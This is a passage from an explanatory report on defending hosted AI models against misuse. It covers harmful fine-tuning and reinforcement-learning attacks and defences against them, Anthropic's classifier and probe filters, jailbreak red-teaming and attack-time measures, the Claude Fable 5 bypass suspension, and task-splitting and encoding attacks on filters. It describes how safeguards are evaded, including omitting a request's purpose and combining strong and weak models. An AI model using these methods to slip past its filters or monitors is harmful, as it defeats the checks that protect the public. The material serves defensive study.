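Gaps of this size could partly be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, partly to see how much harmfulness scores vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. It reports that fine-tuning made safety measurements less consistent.

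Even if the effect is real, similarity explains only a small part of the damage. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to summarise chats still raised its rate of unsafe answers from about 7% to 35.67% when the safety data was least similar. Mixing a few safety examples into the summarising data helped far more, lowering the rate to 2.00%. Springer and colleagues reject similarity as a general explanation, and cite work by Hsiung's own team as evidence that natural measures of similarity predict damage poorly. Both views can be right if similar data is one of several ways to push the weights in a sensitive direction.

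The similarity between safety data and a customer's data may still be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues propose that the company keep several safety-trained versions of a model and fine-tune the one whose safety data is least like the customer's. They also advise keeping safety datasets private so that nobody can use them to design damaging training data.

### Fine-tuning as a service

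Stanford HAI argues that selling fine-tuning for a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one. The provider can still catch problems by checking the training data and testing the finished model, which it could not do if the weights were public.

Providers check both the training data and the finished model. Microsoft scans the data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer which categories failed and does not charge for the job. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on committing crimes, and blocks any model that falls below the pass threshold in any category.

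Early screening of training data was weak. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 plainly harmful instructions, and its fine-tuning service accepted all of them. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, assigned all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so a better filter was already possible. Later screening seems stricter. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the service refused a file although the public tool had flagged none of its examples. The service may have refused a harmless file, or it may have detected something the public tool missed.

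Training examples that are harmless individually can together teach a model a harmful habit, so checking each one separately is not enough. Testing the finished model catches some of these cases, but *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model can look safe in tests and behave differently under conditions that only the customer knows.

A provider can also add its own safety examples to every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca dataset helped less, lowering the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 examples and to 22.1% with 1,000. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

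By late 2026 OpenAI, the company in these early experiments, was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. The notice does not mention misuse as a reason.

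OpenAI had already narrowed the choice of models. According to its guides from June 2026, supervised fine-tuning is limited to three versions of GPT-4.1, the smallest of which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October. Other companies still sell fine-tuning. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a security conference in November, names Amazon Bedrock and Thinking Machines' Tinker as places where customers can do reinforcement fine-tuning.

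### Rewarding the wrong answers

In hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a *grader*, a program or model that replaces the reward model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service that generates several answers to each question and scores them. OpenAI offered the service only for its o4-mini model, which it scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

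The procedure that teaches a model to refuse can also teach it to comply if the grader rewards harmful answers. OpenAI screens the questions automatically, but in this method the grader reveals much of what the customer intends, so a provider has to check the grader too.

Reinforcement learning also seems to do more harm than supervised training. Feng and colleagues compared the two on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using similar amounts of compute. On one set of harmful requests, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 5.75% to 78.59%, while supervised training raised it to at most 68.05%. The model's score on school maths barely changed after reinforcement learning, falling from 89.4% to 89.2%. The supervised versions scored between 33.2% and 87.6%, and the one that kept the most ability was also the least harmful. Reinforcement learning therefore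 let an attacker largely avoid the trade-off between harmfulness and ability found with supervised training.

The attacked model's score on questions that require dangerous expert knowledge also rose from 14.96% to 65.34%. Much of that rise probably comes from the model no longer refusing to answer, rather than from new knowledge.

Reinforcement learning works only when a model's answers differ in score, and defenders can exploit this. If a model gives the same refusal four times, all four get the same score, which provides no basis for changing the weights. OpenAI similarly warns customers that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. Ordinary safety training leaves harmful answers rare but possible, and reinforcement learning can amplify them. Two defences try to prevent this by leaving no such answers to amplify.

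*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) introduced Reward Neutralization, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests as briefly as possible. During this training, any explanation or detail lowers the score, even in a refusal. Cao used 60 to 80 prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, then attacked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on 20 new prompts per subject. After 200 training steps, the unprotected models scored between 7.3 and 9.0 out of 10 for harmfulness. The protected models scored 2.0 or lower at every point Cao reported.

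A protected model can score low without refusing sensibly. In the one example Cao prints, from late in the attack, the model's whole answer is "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." That is useless to an attacker, but it is not a refusal. Cao reports no test of the protected models' ordinary abilities and no attack with a second reinforcement algorithm. A developer would also have to train for each subject separately. Finally, the method gives up the explanations for declining that Bai and colleagues wanted from Constitutional AI.

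*Token Buncher*, from Feng and colleagues, targets *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the reinforcement update is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy, so whatever the attacker rewards, a model with almost no entropy on harmful requests can hardly learn.

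Training the model directly to lower its entropy on a sample of harmful requests worked only partly, because the effect did not carry over to all of the attacker's requests. The team therefore used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding low entropy on harmful requests and closeness to the original model on ordinary ones. This lets the model explore many possible answers, including unusual ones, during the defensive training.

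The other half of the defence, a fallback in case an attack starts to work, adds a little random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens when the request is harmful. The model almost never picks these tokens in normal use, so the noise does not matter. An attack has to move probability away from the refusal and towards other tokens, which amplifies the noise until the model writes gibberish.

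Across three models and four reinforcement algorithms, Token Buncher cut harmfulness scores after an attack by an average of 52.4%, while two earlier defences cut them by 2.7% and 10.1%. It lowered scores on ordinary tasks by about 0.3%. It also remained effective when the attacker changed the training settings, worked directly against the low entropy, or used moderately different requests. Larger differences are harder to defend against, since the method assumes that the defender's sample of harmful requests resembles the attacker's. The tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not establish how well the method would work on much larger ones.

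Low entropy alone does not stop supervised fine-tuning, because the attacker supplies the answers and the model does not have to generate them. Feng and colleagues therefore combined Token Buncher with a separate defence against supervised attacks. They report that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning left the attacker with a model too damaged to be useful.

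## Filters around a hosted model and how much effort they demand of an attacker

An attacker who can only send text to a hosted model has to get past both the model's refusals and the filters around it. An expert now needs many hours to break the best of these filters. The filters also block some honest customers, and much of the design work goes into reducing how many.

Anthropic aims its filters at the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains this choice with the example of an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need detailed, correct answers to many separate questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to them, but a universal one would in effect give them the same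 model without safeguards.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic starts building the filter by writing a set of rules, called a constitution, that lists what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, and the blocked list includes helping someone obtain or purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

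To turn the rules into training data, the team has a model trained only to be helpful write requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The team also adds harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger comes up, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

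The 2025 version had an input classifier and an output classifier, both of them language models fine-tuned for this one job. The output classifier had the harder task, because users expect an answer to appear word by word and the service cannot hold it back until it is complete. After each token t, this classifier estimated the probability pₜ that the whole answer would turn out to be harmful, and the service cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Training minimised

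λ · L_text + Σₜ CE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. CE, the cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Because the sum covers every token, the classifier does better the earlier it recognises a harmful answer. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly. The team includes it, with weight λ, to limit overfitting.

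Anthropic then *red-teamed* a prototype by paying people to attack it. It gave 405 invited participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and probably about 4,700. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in similar detail to the unguarded model. One report looked like a success until the team found that a bug had let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

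The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested only the prototype, which refused far more legitimate requests than later versions did. Anthropic trained a second version for normal use, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreaks with these classifiers and 14% without them.

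### Why a filter cannot simply be made stricter

Because nearly everyone who uses a popular service is honest, a filter with a false refusal rate well under 1% can still block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. The filter blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

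In general, the share of flags that are correct is

c·m / (c·m + f·(1 − m))

where c is the share of malicious requests the filter catches, f the share of legitimate requests it flags, and m the share of all requests that are malicious. When m is one in 100,000, f matters much more than c. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one legitimate request in 105,000.

Now suppose the company lowers the threshold for a flag, so that the filter catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It stops four more malicious requests and blocks about 90,000 more legitimate ones, or about 22,500 for each additional malicious request stopped. These numbers are invented, and the ratio depends on the filter, but lowering the threshold always raises both rates.

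Preventing a chemical attack might justify annoying 10,000 customers, so the first filter could still be worth using if one of the 95 requests would have led to one. But because so few of its flags are correct, a single flag is very weak evidence against the person who set it off, and a company that banned people on that basis would ban almost only innocent people. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on m, which no company knows exactly. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, nearly half of the same filter's flags would be correct.

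To catch more attackers without blocking more customers, a developer needs a filter that tells the two apart better and is cheap enough to run on every request.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's own 2025 design. That design's output classifier checked answers without access to the question. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the text seemed harmless on its own.

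Such disguises can make the model's help worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. These losses are much larger than those Zhu and colleagues found in the most capable models they tested, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the attack. Cunningham and colleagues warn, based on the difference between their two attacks, that someone could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

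Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which checks the question, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, using the question as context. It used about 50% more computing power than the 2025 pair of classifiers.

To reduce the cost, the team added a smaller classifier that screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger classifier for a decision. This eases the base-rate problem. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time and is invisible to the user, so the developer can set that threshold low and miss few harmful exchanges. The new system cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier alone, but much of that saving came from more efficient software and a newer second-stage model. The updated second stage alone was three times cheaper.

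The next saving came from work that the language model does anyway. As a model writes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers for every token. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

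Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can share the same innocent opening. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening, when the right verdict is "harmless so far". The team therefore gave each token t a weight in the training loss proportional to

exp(z̄ₜ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe considers harmless barely count, so it can safely give an innocent opening a low score. A confident alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily, as it should, since one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Averaging keeps a single odd token from setting off the filter.

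The probe and the separate classifier also make different mistakes, which is Casper and colleagues' condition for stacking defences. The probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other, even though all had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers.

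In the final system, a probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the probe's score and the classifier's score count almost equally towards the decision. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

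| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk breaks | Queries by red-teamers | Breaks per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

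The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 24% for the 2025 design.

Refusals fell less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

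The gain in robustness is likely but not certain. If the final system were as easy to break as the oldest one, red-teamers making 198,000 attempts would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk break, assuming breaks occur independently. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds.

Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk break took 30 hours to find.

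OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which classifiers read the model's internal activity and pause the answer if it seems about to turn harmful, while a separate check determines what happens next. For biology, OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

### What an hour of expert time measures

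Companies that red-team their own filters choose the test questions and decide what counts as a successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models from several companies using its own methods. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

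The time this takes varies. Several of the figures in the table come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier model) | over 7 hours (later model) |
| One model, different kinds of request | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
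| Recent models from different companies, same kind of request | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

According to a written summary of the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The institute also found that some closed models with weaker defenses took about as little time to compromise as open ones.

Most of this variation comes from how much work a company puts into defending each subject. A filter trained to recognise biological weapons does nothing about fraud, and the institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Greater capability alone does not make models much harder to jailbreak. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

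Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time, but using a published one takes almost no effort. The testers broke the earlier model in the first row in 10 minutes because they already knew a public attack that worked on it. For the later model, they had to invent a new one. If they had posted it online, anyone could have broken the same model in minutes until the company fixed the weakness.

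The testers are also far better placed than most criminals. OpenAI has given the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some of its defences and enforcement for the tests. An outsider would have to work without this help and might lose several accounts along the way. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts. But those experts keep getting better, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve. The seven-hour figure therefore applies to one team at one time, and the same model may take less time to break a year later.

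Later tests suggest that experts can still break the strongest systems. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, some within hours. In February 2026 the institute announced that automated testing had also broken the best-defended systems. However, a trial-and-error search is likely to produce many flagged attempts, which account-level monitoring could catch.

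OpenAI has since strengthened its models' own refusals. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests without relying on filters, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement. The system card describes a fixed set of test attacks, including cyber ones, that OpenAI built to defeat earlier models. If these are the same tests, the older model was bound to do badly.

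### Counting flags by account

Someone looking for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and a service can count those failures by account. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests, and its filter catches 95% of malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If everyone sends 20 requests, the 100 malicious ones come from five people and the others from about 500,000 honest users. Each attacker sets off about 19 flags, while an honest user has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting off three or more. A rule that selects accounts with at least three flags therefore finds all five attackers and, on average, fewer than one honest user. About 90% of the accounts it selects belong to attackers, whereas less than 1% of individual flags were correct.

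The calculation assumes that false flags occur at random, but in practice the filter repeatedly flags the same toxicologists and security engineers. An attacker can also spread the search for a jailbreak over many accounts, or test ideas on another company's model first. Someone who starts with a working jailbreak may never set off a flag. Counting flags is therefore most useful against people who are still searching for one.

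OpenAI uses this kind of evidence in its service. For accounts it considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use cybersecurity requests, and monitors cover more of the user's activity. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help as problems came up. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that process slow and difficult. But its threat model for cyberattacks also includes a person who combines harmless-looking steps from different sessions and accounts, which no single account's history would show.

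### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one reported bypass took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. The underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safety depended on its filters and refusals.

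Anthropic set those filters to block far more than it thought dangerous. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the filters blocked nearly everything in biology. In what appears to be the launch announcement, Anthropic described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal".

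A flagged request went to a weaker model, so the user still got an answer. If the filter flags 10,000 harmless requests, giving somewhat worse answers is easier to defend than refusing them all. Flagging some harmless requests near the boundary also leaves room for error, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may only unlock something harmless.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report reached the US government, which placed export controls on both models on 12 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. The order required Anthropic to immediately cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic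 could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after the launch. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The government seems to have taken the bypass very seriously, since it used a national security power within days and did not wait for Anthropic to repair the filter.

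Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its view, the technique had reached only into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment concerns the safeguards as a whole more than the bypass.

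The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report would have helped an attacker little. It is less reliable evidence about the technique, because someone else might have used it to get more from the model. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its post includes no results from attempts to get more out of the model this way.

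Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The service sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The new classifier also raises more false alarms in everyday coding and debugging, as expected when a filter is made stricter. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and Kim and colleagues' ban on "purple" showed that a defense can resist known attacks and still fail against new ones.

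The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. In a Fortune report, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started to draft a scale based on four questions:

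- *Capability gain:* how far does the jailbreak take someone beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth:* how many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- *Discoverability:* how easily can someone get hold of the technique?

Anthropic's tests of weaker models are evidence about capability gain, and the UK institute's counts of expert hours are evidence about discoverability. A jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, one that took an expert 100 hours to find may unlock a great deal, and one that anybody can find may unlock nothing new.

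By August Anthropic had reduced some of the false alarms. It rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for how well it resists jailbreaks compared with the old one. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, including those from professional researchers.

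## What a filter cannot know about a user's purpose

A virologist and someone planning an attack may ask a model the same question. Even a filter that interpreted every word correctly might be unable to tell them apart, because the purpose of a dual-use request depends on the person asking and may not appear in the text.

### The same words from different people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is malicious. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster never shows to the model. A model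 could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

A simple calculation makes the argument more exact. Suppose a service gives the same response to everyone who sends a certain text. Let q be the share of senders who mean harm, B the benefit of answering an honest sender, and H the harm of answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm when

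(1 − q) · B > q · H

which is the same as q < B/(B + H). If H is 1,000 times B, the service should answer only when fewer than about one sender in 1,000 is malicious. A perfect reader of text could at best estimate q, B and H correctly for each text. It would still have to either help the malicious senders or turn away the honest ones.

It makes sense to answer a request for a deadline reminder email and accept that some fraudsters will get one too. For detailed weapon instructions, the potential harm is so large that refusing makes sense even if nearly everyone who asks is honest. Some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor give sexual images of children as an example, and agree that developers should train models to refuse such requests.

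They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because that inconveniences honest users far less than refusing all emails would. So they accept more trained refusal than the essay's title suggests. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is about what share of harmful requests resemble the email rather than the weapon.

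Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that information about making pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part, but this example is now dated. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could no longer rule out that its current models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. That raises H and justifies refusing more biology questions, but it does not make it easier to tell why a user is asking any one of them.

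### A forbidden sum

Harm can also come from combining answers that are harmless separately. Suppose a filter must keep the sum of two numbers secret but may reveal either number, because many honest people need one or the other. The filter blocks every answer that contains the sum. A user can still get the sum by asking for each number in a separate conversation and adding them up, even though the filter works exactly as designed.

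Judging each answer more strictly does not help when a user can combine answers to work out a secret. Suppose two answers each give a random digit from 0 to 9, and the secret is the last digit of their sum. A user who learns only one digit knows nothing about the secret, because all ten possibilities remain equally likely, but a user who learns both knows it exactly. A filter that measured how much each answer revealed on its own would therefore get zero for both. To protect the secret, the operator must either withhold a digit from people who legitimately need it or keep track of who has learned what.

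*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case, in which a forbidden text consists of permitted parts and a structure that determines how they fit together. If a user requests the parts in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no access to the other parts.

Splitting a task into separate requests works only if the user knows how the task is structured and which parts to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues point out that every text is made of letters, but a model that supplies letters does not help someone who doesn't already know the text. Splitting is therefore most useful to a person who understands the overall plan but lacks the skill or time to carry out the parts. It is less useful to complete novices, the people Anthropic's biology filter is meant to keep from developing known biological weapons.

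A later paper on the same problem, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), concludes that developers should measure what an adversary can infer from a model's answers, instead of checking whether each answer is dangerous. It adds that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users, such as those who needed the withheld digit in the earlier example.

An attacker with more than one model can split a harmful task into parts that are not all harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly does not. The strong model does the difficult but harmless parts, and the weak model does the easy but harmful parts. In the paper's formal version, the attacker can send a limited number of requests to any of the available models,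 using earlier answers to write later requests, and wins if any output meets a given harmful condition.

On one set of programming tasks, two models used together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither got much above 3% alone. The gain was smaller for weak models that could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The result also applies only to attackers who cannot do the work unaided or who want to automate it.

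In these experiments, the strong model did nothing that its developer would have wanted it to refuse, so better refusal training would not have changed the outcome. The weak language models date from 2023, and freely available models have since become far more capable. Attackers can now give these newer models larger parts of a harmful task and need the strong model for less.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

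Glukhov and colleagues go further and give two arguments that no filter can reliably judge even a single text by its meaning.

The simpler argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can work out. For any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A filter that blocked all malicious programs and no others would have to do exactly that. But the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a method that is never wrong, so virus scanners are useful despite it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, but note that judging what a program will do is difficult in practice too.

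Their other argument covers texts of limited length, and it needs three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user specifies.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the user can decode it.
- The filter checks only the answer and does not know the code.

For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the first into the second. Every permitted text might therefore be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter has to block it too. The only consistent policies are then to allow everything or to allow nothing.

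These assumptions are strong. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions for disguising an answer, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's tests. A filter that reads both the question and the answer, as Anthropic's newer ones do, may find those instructions in the question. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof does not cover such filters, or filters that read the model's internal activity.

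*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that check the prompt. Its proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a cryptographic puzzle that hides a message and takes little work to create but a set amount of computing time to solve. If a prompt contains a harmful instruction locked in such a puzzle, a model that can spend the time will solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that has to run much faster can't solve the puzzle or even detect that the prompt contains an instruction. Assuming such puzzles exist, the paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones.

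They also prove a result about filters on answers that holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client.

These theorems show that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. Ordinary chat models do not normally solve cryptographic puzzles hidden in prompts. The assumption that a filter runs faster than the model is realistic, because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would double the cost of the service. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters without access to the model's internals. This supports the recent move towards probes, which these results do not cover.

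Even a perfect probe, though, detects only how the model interprets the text. When someone asks for one of the two harmless digits, the model is correct to interpret the request as harmless. Better filters might in practice catch hidden codes and puzzles, but a plain request with an unstated purpose contains nothing for them to detect.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

A US government test gives some idea of how much a model's refusals depend on the user admitting to a bad purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

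CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. Because so much security work is dual-use, CAISI wrote every request to include a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, working step by step for up to 300 turns. The model refused none of these. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request is not openly malicious.

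That conclusion is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than the stated purpose. One used single questions and the other used long tasks with software tools, for which a model may have had less safety training. Ten tasks is also a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of them. And complying was not clearly a mistake, because security researchers write exploits for known flaws to find out how serious they are.

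CAISI also repeated the 30 requests with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and even the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers. An attacker may therefore do better with a plain request that leaves out the purpose than with a jailbreak, although CAISI did not test the same requests both ways.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters, as a third-party deployer might. It tested the American models with their developers' filters on, so differences between their results and GLM-5.2's reflect those filters as well as the models' trained refusals.

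### Misuse that looked like ordinary work

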